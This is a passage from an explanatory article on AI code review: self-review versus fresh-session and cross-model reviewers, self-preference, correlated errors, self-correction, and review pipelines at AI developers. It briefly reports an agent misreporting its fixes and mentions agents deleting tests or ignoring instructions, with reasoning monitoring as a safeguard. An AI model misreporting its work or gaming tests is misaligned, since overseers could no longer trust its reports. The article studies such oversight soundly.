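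*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 3.5% to 13% when a question followed earlier chat, and that most of the decline occurred within the first 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Starting a new session could therefore help even with a fairly short review, for reasons unrelated to authorship.

Du and colleagues suggest a remedy that resembles a fresh session. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then answers from that copy alone. On word problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can pick out everything it needs, which is harder in a real drafting conversation than in a problem whose facts are all in one place.

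### Errors in the history

A drafting conversation may also contain failed attempts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of earlier mistakes from that of conversation length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn.

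When all the earlier answers were right, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the longer context. Histories with some wrong answers were the same length, so any further drop had to come from the errors. Both longer context and earlier errors reduced accuracy. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone had almost no effect over 100 turns, but accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by the errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

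*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on harder problems. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10% to 20%, and the models' new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The effect remained when a model had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. A same-session reviewer could therefore recognize a fault in its patch and still write a correction with a similar fault.

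Neither result shows that authorship is the cause. A wrong attempt might mislead a model just as much if the model knew it came from someone else. The experiments also measured problem solving, and the effect could be different when a model reviews finished work.

### An experiment to separate length from authorship

Conversation length can't explain all of the earlier findings. Tsui moved an error from the user's turn to the model's without changing the conversation's length, and Khullar and colleagues put a model's own patches and another model's patches in the same position. But those conversations were short. In a long drafting session, length, failed attempts and authorship could all affect the review, and comparing that session with a fresh one measures only their combined effect.

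A researcher could separate them by having a model complete long tasks and collecting its correct work and its natural mistakes. The same model would then review each piece of work in four settings, with the same original request and question each time. The percentages below are invented to show how the results would be read.

| Setting | Long context | Contains drafting conversation | Work appears in model's own turns | Faulty work caught |
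|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | no | no | no | 60% |
| After an unrelated conversation of equal length | yes | no | no | 52% |
| After the drafting conversation, shown as another model's transcript | yes | yes | no | 48% |
| Original session | yes | yes | yes | 35% |

Each row changes one main feature of the row above it. In this example, length lowers the reviewer's result by 8 percentage points, the content of the drafting conversation lowers it by another 4, and presenting the work as the reviewer's own lowers it by another 13. If the last two rows had the same result, there would be no sign that authorship mattered, however well the fresh session did.

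The researcher would also need to count false rejections. Repeating the test with short tasks would help separate the effects of length and authorship, because only the effect of length should shrink. Running it with reasoning on and off would show whether the protection Sinha and colleagues found in a simple adding task extends to reviews.

If length is the main problem, developers could condense the conversation before the review. A fresh session that has to read an enormous codebase might then do no better than the original one. If authorship is the main problem, condensing the conversation wouldn't be enough as long as the work still appeared in the model's own turn.

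## Reviewers from another model, and reviews that lead to revision

A model has the same blind spots in a new session because its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to text, haven't changed. It may therefore approve a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested for this with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had given them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its mistakes are. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors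 would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

Anchoring on the visible answer doesn't explain most of this, because the models gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time when they answered the questions again without seeing their wrong answers. Solving the problem again was therefore a poor check. Across the five sets of questions, the models accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers when they checked this way, compared with 68% to 76% when they only judged the answer they were shown.

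Asking the reviewer a narrower question worked better. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a specific question about the image. A fresh instance answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the first answer is accepted only if the fresh instance's answer supports it. The method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. The average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected also rose, from 57.8% to 61.2%, so the reviewer had not just become stricter. The method achieved this with the same model weights throughout, but 61.2% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

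### Self-preference

A model may also approve its own work because of how the work is written. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score text it generated above equally good text from others. Unlike self-attribution bias, it can appear even in a fresh context that doesn't name the author.

Researchers had already noticed this tendency in chatbot benchmarks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their summaries with those by other models and people, without being told who wrote which. When the preferences of two models for their own summaries were added together, the total was more than 100%. If both had judged only quality and agreed on it, the total would have been 100%, with one preferring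 its own summary with 60% confidence, for example, and the other with 40%.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them, though Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Swapping the order of the two summaries being compared also reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

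Much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may just be poor judgment. A judge that couldn't answer a question also can't judge answers to it, so it may prefer another model's wrong answer to the right one almost as often as it prefers its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this to four earlier sets of experiments. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

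The remainder varied widely. On a set of exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than it favored other models' wrong answers. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries by 18 to 23 points less than it favored other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and it may not always have been right.

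The other 90% still matters to someone choosing a reviewer, because the judge approves wrong answers either way. But the remedy is a more capable judge, and a different model that is no more capable may not help.

More recent results also conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did, and even the two models with the lowest-ranked answers favored their own. This comparison controls for the quality of the answers but not for the judges' taste. A model that favors caution will write cautious answers and also rank other models' cautious answers highly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text in data on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of models to favor text written by any model.

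### Strictness in reviews of AI-written papers

Differences in strictness between reviewers can be much larger than self-preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, 39 each. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, which ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. All three then reviewed every paper and scored it from 0 to 10, with access to its code and results.

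| Author of the papers | Score from Claude Code | Score from Codex | Score from Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| All three | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Claude Code and Codex gave their own papers the highest scores, while Kimi Code gave its own the lowest. The strictest and most lenient reviewers were 2.8 points apart on average. The agents gave their own papers an average of 4.5 and the others' papers 4.0. Differences in strictness and quality cancel out in this comparison, so the agents favored their own papers by about half a point.

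Even that half point may not all be favoritism. Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while both other reviewers preferred Claude Code's. But when Zhang and colleagues inspected the papers, they found that 5% of Codex's and 31% of Claude Code's contained mismatches with their code or results. A reviewer that checks results closely would have good reason to prefer Codex's papers.

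If a pipeline required a score of 5, the choice of reviewer would affect the results far more than self-favoring would. Kimi Code's averages are all at least 5, and the other two reviewers' averages are all below 5.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

A reviewer can miss an author's errors without favoring the author, simply by making the same mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how this affects the value of a review, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept generating answers until a reviewer accepted one:

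gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the reviewer instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points.

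The gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers, larger when they reviewed answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they reviewed answers from other families. Reviewers accepted more of the wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more than weaker models from reviewing their own work, but they were more useful as reviewers for other families.

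One reason may be that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a separate review to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reviews also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

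Models from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more when two models come from the same developer, and also when both models are more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), open-weight models judged the same claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable outside reviewer may therefore judge better but give a less independent review.

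### One review from each of two models

Song tested outside reviewers on the 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors from the earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the artifacts. The strongest outside reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When both models saw only the artifact, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1% and Claude in a fresh session had 28.6%, not a significant difference. The table shows the combined findings of pairs of reviews. Its last two rows leave out one artifact because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

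| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same artifacts as the row above | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews. Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance.

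The mixed pair might have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 has different blind spots, or because it found more errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 planted errors, more than Claude found in any fresh-session review. Replacing a weaker Claude review with GPT-5.4's would probably help even if the two models had the same blind spots. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need an outside model that finds about as many errors alone as a second Claude review does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes close, with an F1 of 29.0%. Adding it as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

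The two models' misses overlapped more than chance would predict. Claude missed 62.7% of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If the misses had been unrelated, the models would have had about 54 misses in common (0.627 × 0.573, or about 36% of the errors). They had 65. Similar training could explain this, but so could a set of errors that are hard for any reviewer.

Song's experiment may also understate the value of an outside model, because Claude had planted the errors. GPT-5.4 might have a larger advantage with mistakes that came from Claude's real misconceptions. But Song also reanalyzed older models' checks of 649 faulty responses from another benchmark. In that data, a mixed pair of reviews found only 0.5 percentage points more than two reviews by the model that wrote the responses, and the difference was not significant.

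The best reviewer also depended on the type of artifact. Claude had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer did better than every Claude review. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false positives to gaps in their knowledge, which usually led them to claim that a feature or tool from the author's developer did not exist.

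### Revising without outside feedback

False alarms do more harm when the author revises the work in response, because a right answer can be replaced with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using models that are now several generations old. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then used the review to answer again. The table gives their accuracy.

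| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2, word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the known right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This method can't make a right answer wrong, because the model stops revising once its answer is right. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

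Llama 2's accuracy on word problems fell to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. Extra answers were also more useful without criticism. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine answers per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

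The general claim in the paper's title no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports improvements on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning problems and word games, most consistently where answers were easy to verify. Some stronger models gained little, and some weaker ones could not fix the errors.

Developers can now also train models to correct themselves. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes several such methods, including SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns. Models may already have had some of this ability without such training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models without special training in long reasoning often recovered from errors planted in their reasoning.

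A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at correcting its remaining errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of 500 word problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections. Those 30 were also probably the hardest problems in the set.

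Revision can still lower accuracy in recent models. When Jin and colleagues had models review and revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. Asking the narrower questions about the image prevented the decline but fixed very little, leaving accuracy at about 41%.

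An agent's own ratings don't reliably show whether its revisions help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents revised their work whenever they scored it below a threshold. The scores Claude Code gave its own work rose after 88% of its revisions to experiments, but only 43% of its revisions to papers. Because the agents revised only low-scoring work, some scores would have risen on a second rating even if nothing had changed.

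### Counting what each rejection achieves

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the result of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution. Gemini received each rejected solution back with the reviewer's criticism and had one chance to revise it.

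The reviewer was Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, or Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Every reviewer judged the same 100 solutions, so luck in the first attempts can't explain the differences between them. The reviewers saw only the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, so Gemini's self-review was closer to a fresh-context review than to a same-session one.

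| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (same model) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors, but its reviews did not lead to a statistically significant improvement, while gpt-oss-20b's did. Gemini's reviews produced one repair for every 6.6 rejections, compared with one for every 2.3 from gpt-oss-20b. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so the experiment doesn't establish that the outside reviewer produced better results overall.

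Gemini's false rejections did little damage because Gemini kept its correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases when revising. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. In one of these, the reviewer rejected the correct answer, 17, by citing an irrelevant theorem about circles, and the revised answer was 7. If Gemini had abandoned all 18 correct answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no review.

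Gemini usually failed to fix the errors it caught. Of the 41 wrong answers that it rejected as reviewer, it repaired nine, left nine unchanged and replaced 23 with different wrong answers. With gpt-oss-20b's criticism, it repaired 12 of 27 wrong answers and replaced another 12 with different wrong ones. The criticism from gpt-oss-20b may have been more useful, or the errors it caught may have been easier to fix.

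The two reviewers may have differed more in strictness than in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaging the share of wrong answers each rejected with the share of right answers it accepted gives 75% for Gemini and 77% for gpt-oss-20b. The figure for gpt-oss-20b may be too low, because 16% of its reviews hit a usage limit and counted as acceptances. A stricter gpt-oss-20b might have caught as many errors as Gemini while rejecting more right answers.

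A strict reviewer does more harm as the author improves, because more of the answers it rejects are right. If the author were right 90% of the time and the reviewers kept the same rejection rates, Gemini would reject about 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of every 100 answers. The outside reviewer would reject about 2 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

This study can't separate the effects of capability and independence either, because the two reviewers differed in both model family and ability. The outside reviewer also used more text per problem, so it may have worked through the problems more fully. The study used 100 problems, one author model and one review prompt, and Tanveer describes it as a pilot. The missing early steps could have contributed to the false rejections, although both reviewers saw the same shortened solutions.

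### Whether authors are lenient or strict

Gemini rejected 35% of its own right answers, but this doesn't contradict the evidence that models go easy on their own work, because the studies made different comparisons. Tanveer compared several reviewers on one model's answers, so the result shows that Gemini was stricter than gpt-oss-20b. The experiment can't rule out that Gemini would have been even stricter with another model's answers. Jin and colleagues compared how each reviewer treated its own errors and other models' errors, which can reveal leniency toward one's own work.

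The studies also differed in where the work appeared in the conversation. The inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found depended on the patch being in the model's own turn, but the work in Tanveer's self-reviews did not appear there.

Even in fresh contexts, same-model reviewers erred in different directions. In 27 of Jin and colleagues' 30 combinations of model and question set, the share of wrong answers the model accepted was larger than the share of right answers it rejected. Gemini did the opposite, accepting 15% of its wrong answers and rejecting 35% of its right ones. Knowing that a model is reviewing its own work is therefore not enough to predict whether it will approve too much or too little. A team would have to test its own reviewer on both correct and faulty work, because a test made up only of errors would have ranked Gemini first without measuring how often it rejected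 right answers.

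## Current practice in AI code review, and what the reviewer should be shown

AI reviewers now check a large share of new software. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers propose a change by opening a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it into the project. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that by June 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, had done more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on the site involved an agent. According to *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026), Copilot has also been able to approve pull requests since September.

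Without an AI review, many changes may get no review at all. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells to software teams, on 22,000 developers. As these developers' teams came to rely more on AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how the team checks that code.

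Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reviews the changes in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, the tests run again on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate review looks for security problems, and unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.

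A classifier then estimates how risky the change is and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can switch off a new feature or undo a change quickly.

The votes can only remove findings, so they can raise precision but not recall. They can't add a bug that all the bug-hunting agents missed, and they can discard a real bug that only one agent understood. A similar filter in Song's follow-up experiment raised F1 only slightly.

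The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. In those cases, the only person who checks the change may be the engineer who asked Claude for it and watched it develop.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team had reverted 10 out of 100 changes in June, and the number of changes then doubled while the share reverted fell by 40%, it would have reverted 12 out of 200 in September.

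These figures can't show how much the fresh-context review contributed, because they cover the whole process, from the first tests to the staged release, and the team had no comparison group of changes that skipped only that review. Claude may also have written better code by September, or the average change may have become smaller and safer. Reverts also undercount faults, because the team sometimes fixes a fault with another change or switches the feature off.

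The process has also had problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer's test score improves. If the test set contains only incidents, though, a reviewer could improve its score just by becoming stricter.

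### Serious bugs in changes that Claude had passed

paddo points out that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, so all of them may share a blind spot. In paddo's own projects, a model from another company (OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini) reviews changes after Claude has done so. Claude then checks the second model's findings against the code.

There are 51 such reviews in paddo's logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026, all of changes that Claude had already passed. Forty-five found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. Codex and Grok separately found a bug that made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another bug, in how the program handled file paths, let one user read another's files.

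The 51 reviews covered far fewer than 51 separate changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code also changed between Claude's review and the second model's, so a few of the bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed it. Claude's reviews ran at a medium effort setting, and a more thorough review might have caught more bugs.

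The most important missing control is a second Claude review of the same changes. Reviews by the same model vary from run to run, so without a second review the logs can't show how many bugs Claude was unable to see and how many it missed by chance. It would also help to reverse the order and count the bugs Claude finds in changes that Codex has passed.

Claude rejected about a quarter of the second models' findings as wrong. Some of these may have been real bugs, since Claude had already missed others that the second models found.

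paddo does have some evidence that models repeat their mistakes. When models attempted real changes from an earlier project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. That is a test of writing code, but a model that repeatedly overlooks a requirement while writing could easily overlook it in review too. On another change, no model from any company succeeded.

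### OpenAI's reviewers

At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it. They decided to accept somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A finding is worth reporting if this value is positive:

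value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose each finding takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If 75% of findings are correct, checking them saves time overall when a real bug would have wasted more than 20 minutes (0.75 × 20 − 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 0). If only 25% are correct, the bug would have to waste more than 100 minutes. A reviewer that raises many false alarms can therefore be worth using on payment code but not on a personal script, where bugs usually do less harm.

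Codex and the code reviewer use the same underlying model. The reviewer's comments led to a code change 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. The reviewer also found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and giving it less time to reason hurt its performance more on Codex's code.

Shared blind spots could explain these differences, but the remaining bugs in Codex's code may also be harder to find, and the people responsible for it may be less inclined to act on a comment. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They could have tested for shared blind spots by having an equally capable model from another company review the same changes.

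Another OpenAI team has gone further in replacing human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until all the agents approve. People may review a change but don't have to. The team accepts some faults because it can correct them with little effort, and Lopopolo warns that this would be irresponsible for teams that produce changes more slowly. The product was an internal beta, so a missed fault probably did less harm than it would in a bank's software.

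OpenAI also built its ChatGPT advertising product without human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The team relied on several layers of tests, and reviewers went through pull requests in batches.

### The artifact and the code around it

A reviewer often needs to see more than the changed lines. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found many important problems from the changed lines alone but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Another file may contain a check that makes a dangerous-looking line safe, or code that depends on a harmless-looking line and breaks because of it.

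Comments in the code can also contain the author's opinions about it. A reviewer may accept a comment such as "the input has already been validated" without looking for the validation. Removing all comments would hide useful information, so it is better to ask the reviewer to check any comment that a finding or an approval depends on.

Existing code can distract or mislead too. Lopopolo found that Codex copies patterns already in the codebase, including poor ones. A reviewer might accept a bad pattern because it appears everywhere else.

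To avoid self-attribution bias, a pipeline should present the patch in the user's turn of a new session, as a proposal from an unnamed source. The reviewer also doesn't need permission to edit the code. Course slides from UT Austin on using one model to review another's work contrast a fresh, read-only reviewer with one that can "silently repair anything it dislikes". Nobody reviews those silent repairs, and the author never learns about the fault.

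### Requirements

Requirements can help a reviewer notice omissions and avoid false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues mention that some false alarms come from misread intentions, because a reviewer often has to guess what a developer wanted.

Claude Code users can give the reviewer the requirements by keeping a written specification with the code and having Claude check every change against it, as Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes. The reviewer may then look only for what the specification mentions, so a pipeline could ask for two separate passes, one to check the change against the request and one to look for anything else that could go wrong.

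A more serious problem arises if the author wrote the specification. Suppose a user asks for dates in the British order, and the agent writes a plan that puts the month first. A reviewer who compares the patch with that plan will find that they match. The reviewer should therefore receive the user's request in its original words, with any later plan marked as the author's interpretation.

### Test results

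Tests can reveal faults that are hard to find by reading the code, and their results don't depend on how the reviewer feels about the author. But a passing result shows only that the code behaves as the tests expect. An agent that misunderstood a date format may have written tests with the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who sees that all the tests passed may also check untested behavior less carefully.

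In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) used a simple check on new tests written by an agent. A program introduced a bug that the old tests would miss, and the new tests had to fail. One such bug removed the check on a login token's signature. If the new tests had still passed, their passing would not have been evidence that the signature check worked.

The reviewer should get test results from the system that ran the tests, because the author's summary can be wrong even when the patch is right. One of Schmalbach's agents reported fixing four failing login tests, but only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the discrepancy.

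### The author's explanation

A reviewer can learn from the author's explanation why the author avoided an obvious solution, which parts are uncertain and what the author didn't test. The explanation can also persuade the reviewer that faulty work is sound, as agents' accounts often did with Sun and colleagues' judges.

Schmalbach tested whether reviewers benefit when agents have to report in more detail. In 30 pairs of runs, the same model did the same task, once after an ordinary request and once under a written contract that listed the evidence it had to provide. Three model reviewers then rated each result. They saw the task, the changes, the agent's report and the test result, but didn't know which instructions the agent had received.

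| Measure | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reports listing changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports stating known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewers' rating of the evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Reviews that approved the work outright | 86% | 93% |

The rise in the evidence rating was statistically significant, but the rise in approvals was not. The contract increased the agents' token use by 13% and their running time by 38%.

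All the work in the experiment was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether better reports help reviewers find faults. Detailed reports would do harm if they also raised approvals of faulty work. A higher evidence rating may only mean the report looks thorough. The agents and reviewers also came from the same family of models, and may have had similar standards for a good report.

A pipeline can separate the facts in the agent's explanation from its verdict on the work. The reviewer can check the commands the agent ran, the cases it didn't test and its reason for keeping an odd-looking line. The pipeline could leave out sentences like "The fix is complete and robust", which give the reviewer nothing to check.

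### The author's reasoning

The full reasoning behind a patch can reveal what the final explanation leaves out. For example, the agent might have rejected a safer design to save time, or deleted a test that kept failing. The reasoning can also help someone trace where a misunderstanding began.

When the reviewer is judging whether the patch works, though, the reasoning behind it is the material most likely to bias the verdict, because it can mislead even a reviewer who didn't write it. Its length alone can also make the reviewer less accurate. The review request may add to the bias. One option in the UT Austin slides is to give Claude the full record of Codex's session and ask whether it agrees with the diagnosis, which encourages Claude to start from Codex's conclusion.

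A pipeline could have one instance judge the patch without the agent's reasoning and another search that reasoning for signs of deleted tests, ignored instructions and other misconduct. Trębacz and colleagues treat code review and the monitoring of a model's reasoning as complementary safeguards. If the second instance finds something suspicious, it can pass on the fact ("the agent deleted this test") without the agent's argument for doing it.

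### Earlier reviews

Earlier reviews can save effort. They can also remind a reviewer to check something it would otherwise take for granted, as the comment about missing values did for the developers in Spadini and colleagues' study. But an earlier approval may make a reviewer search less thoroughly, and later reviewers may repeat an earlier false alarm.

General lessons from past reviews carry less of this risk than opinions about the current change. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, when a reviewer flags the same kind of mistake for the second time, the correction goes into a file that later reviewers read. A rule such as "always check that refunds are counted once" shows the next reviewer where to look without revealing whether anyone approved the current change. But a wrong rule would affect every later review, so someone has to check the rules too.

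When a second reviewer is meant to give an independent opinion, the pipeline should hide the first review until the second is finished, for the same reason that some screening programmes use a blind second reading. The pipeline can then merge duplicate findings. A reviewer checking a particular finding has to see it, but doesn't need to know who reported it or how many other reviewers agreed.

### The case against full isolation

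A completely isolated reviewer would see only the changed lines. This would remove the author's influence but also hide information the reviewer may need. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a practitioner's account of reviewing code with several agents, lists context the reviewer couldn't see as one of three reasons why reviewers' findings turned out to be wrong.

Evidence of the author's intent is especially easy to lose. Suppose an agent keeps a seemingly redundant check because removing it broke an older version of the app. If that reason appears only in the drafting conversation, a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation may reject the patch, and the agent may then remove the check to satisfy the reviewer. Lopopolo's team avoids some of this loss by storing plans and decision logs with the code, so an agent in a new session can look up the reason for a decision without reading the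 entire conversation.

A fresh session also has to process information that the original session already has. It usually processes much less text than the drafting session did, but the difference shrinks if the reviewer has to explore a large codebase. Reviews by Anthropic's managed service, which uses several agents, cost $15 to $25 on average, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A single fresh-session review would normally cost less.

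### When isolation is worth its false alarms

An invented example shows how a team could weigh missed faults against wrong rejections. Of 1,000 patches, 100 are faulty. A reviewer in the original session catches 50 of these and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good patches. An isolated reviewer, who sees only the patch, catches 60 but wrongly rejects 180.

Isolation therefore catches 10 more faults at the price of 90 more false rejections. If *M* is the cost of a missed fault and *R* is the cost of a false rejection, isolation pays when

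10 × *M* > 90 × *R*, or *M* > 9 × *R*

If a false rejection wastes 20 minutes of a developer's time, a missed fault would have to waste more than three hours. A fault in a payment system could easily take up that much time, but a misaligned button probably wouldn't.

The threshold depends heavily on how common faults are. In general, it is:

(good patches / faulty patches) × (increase in false rejection rate / increase in recall)

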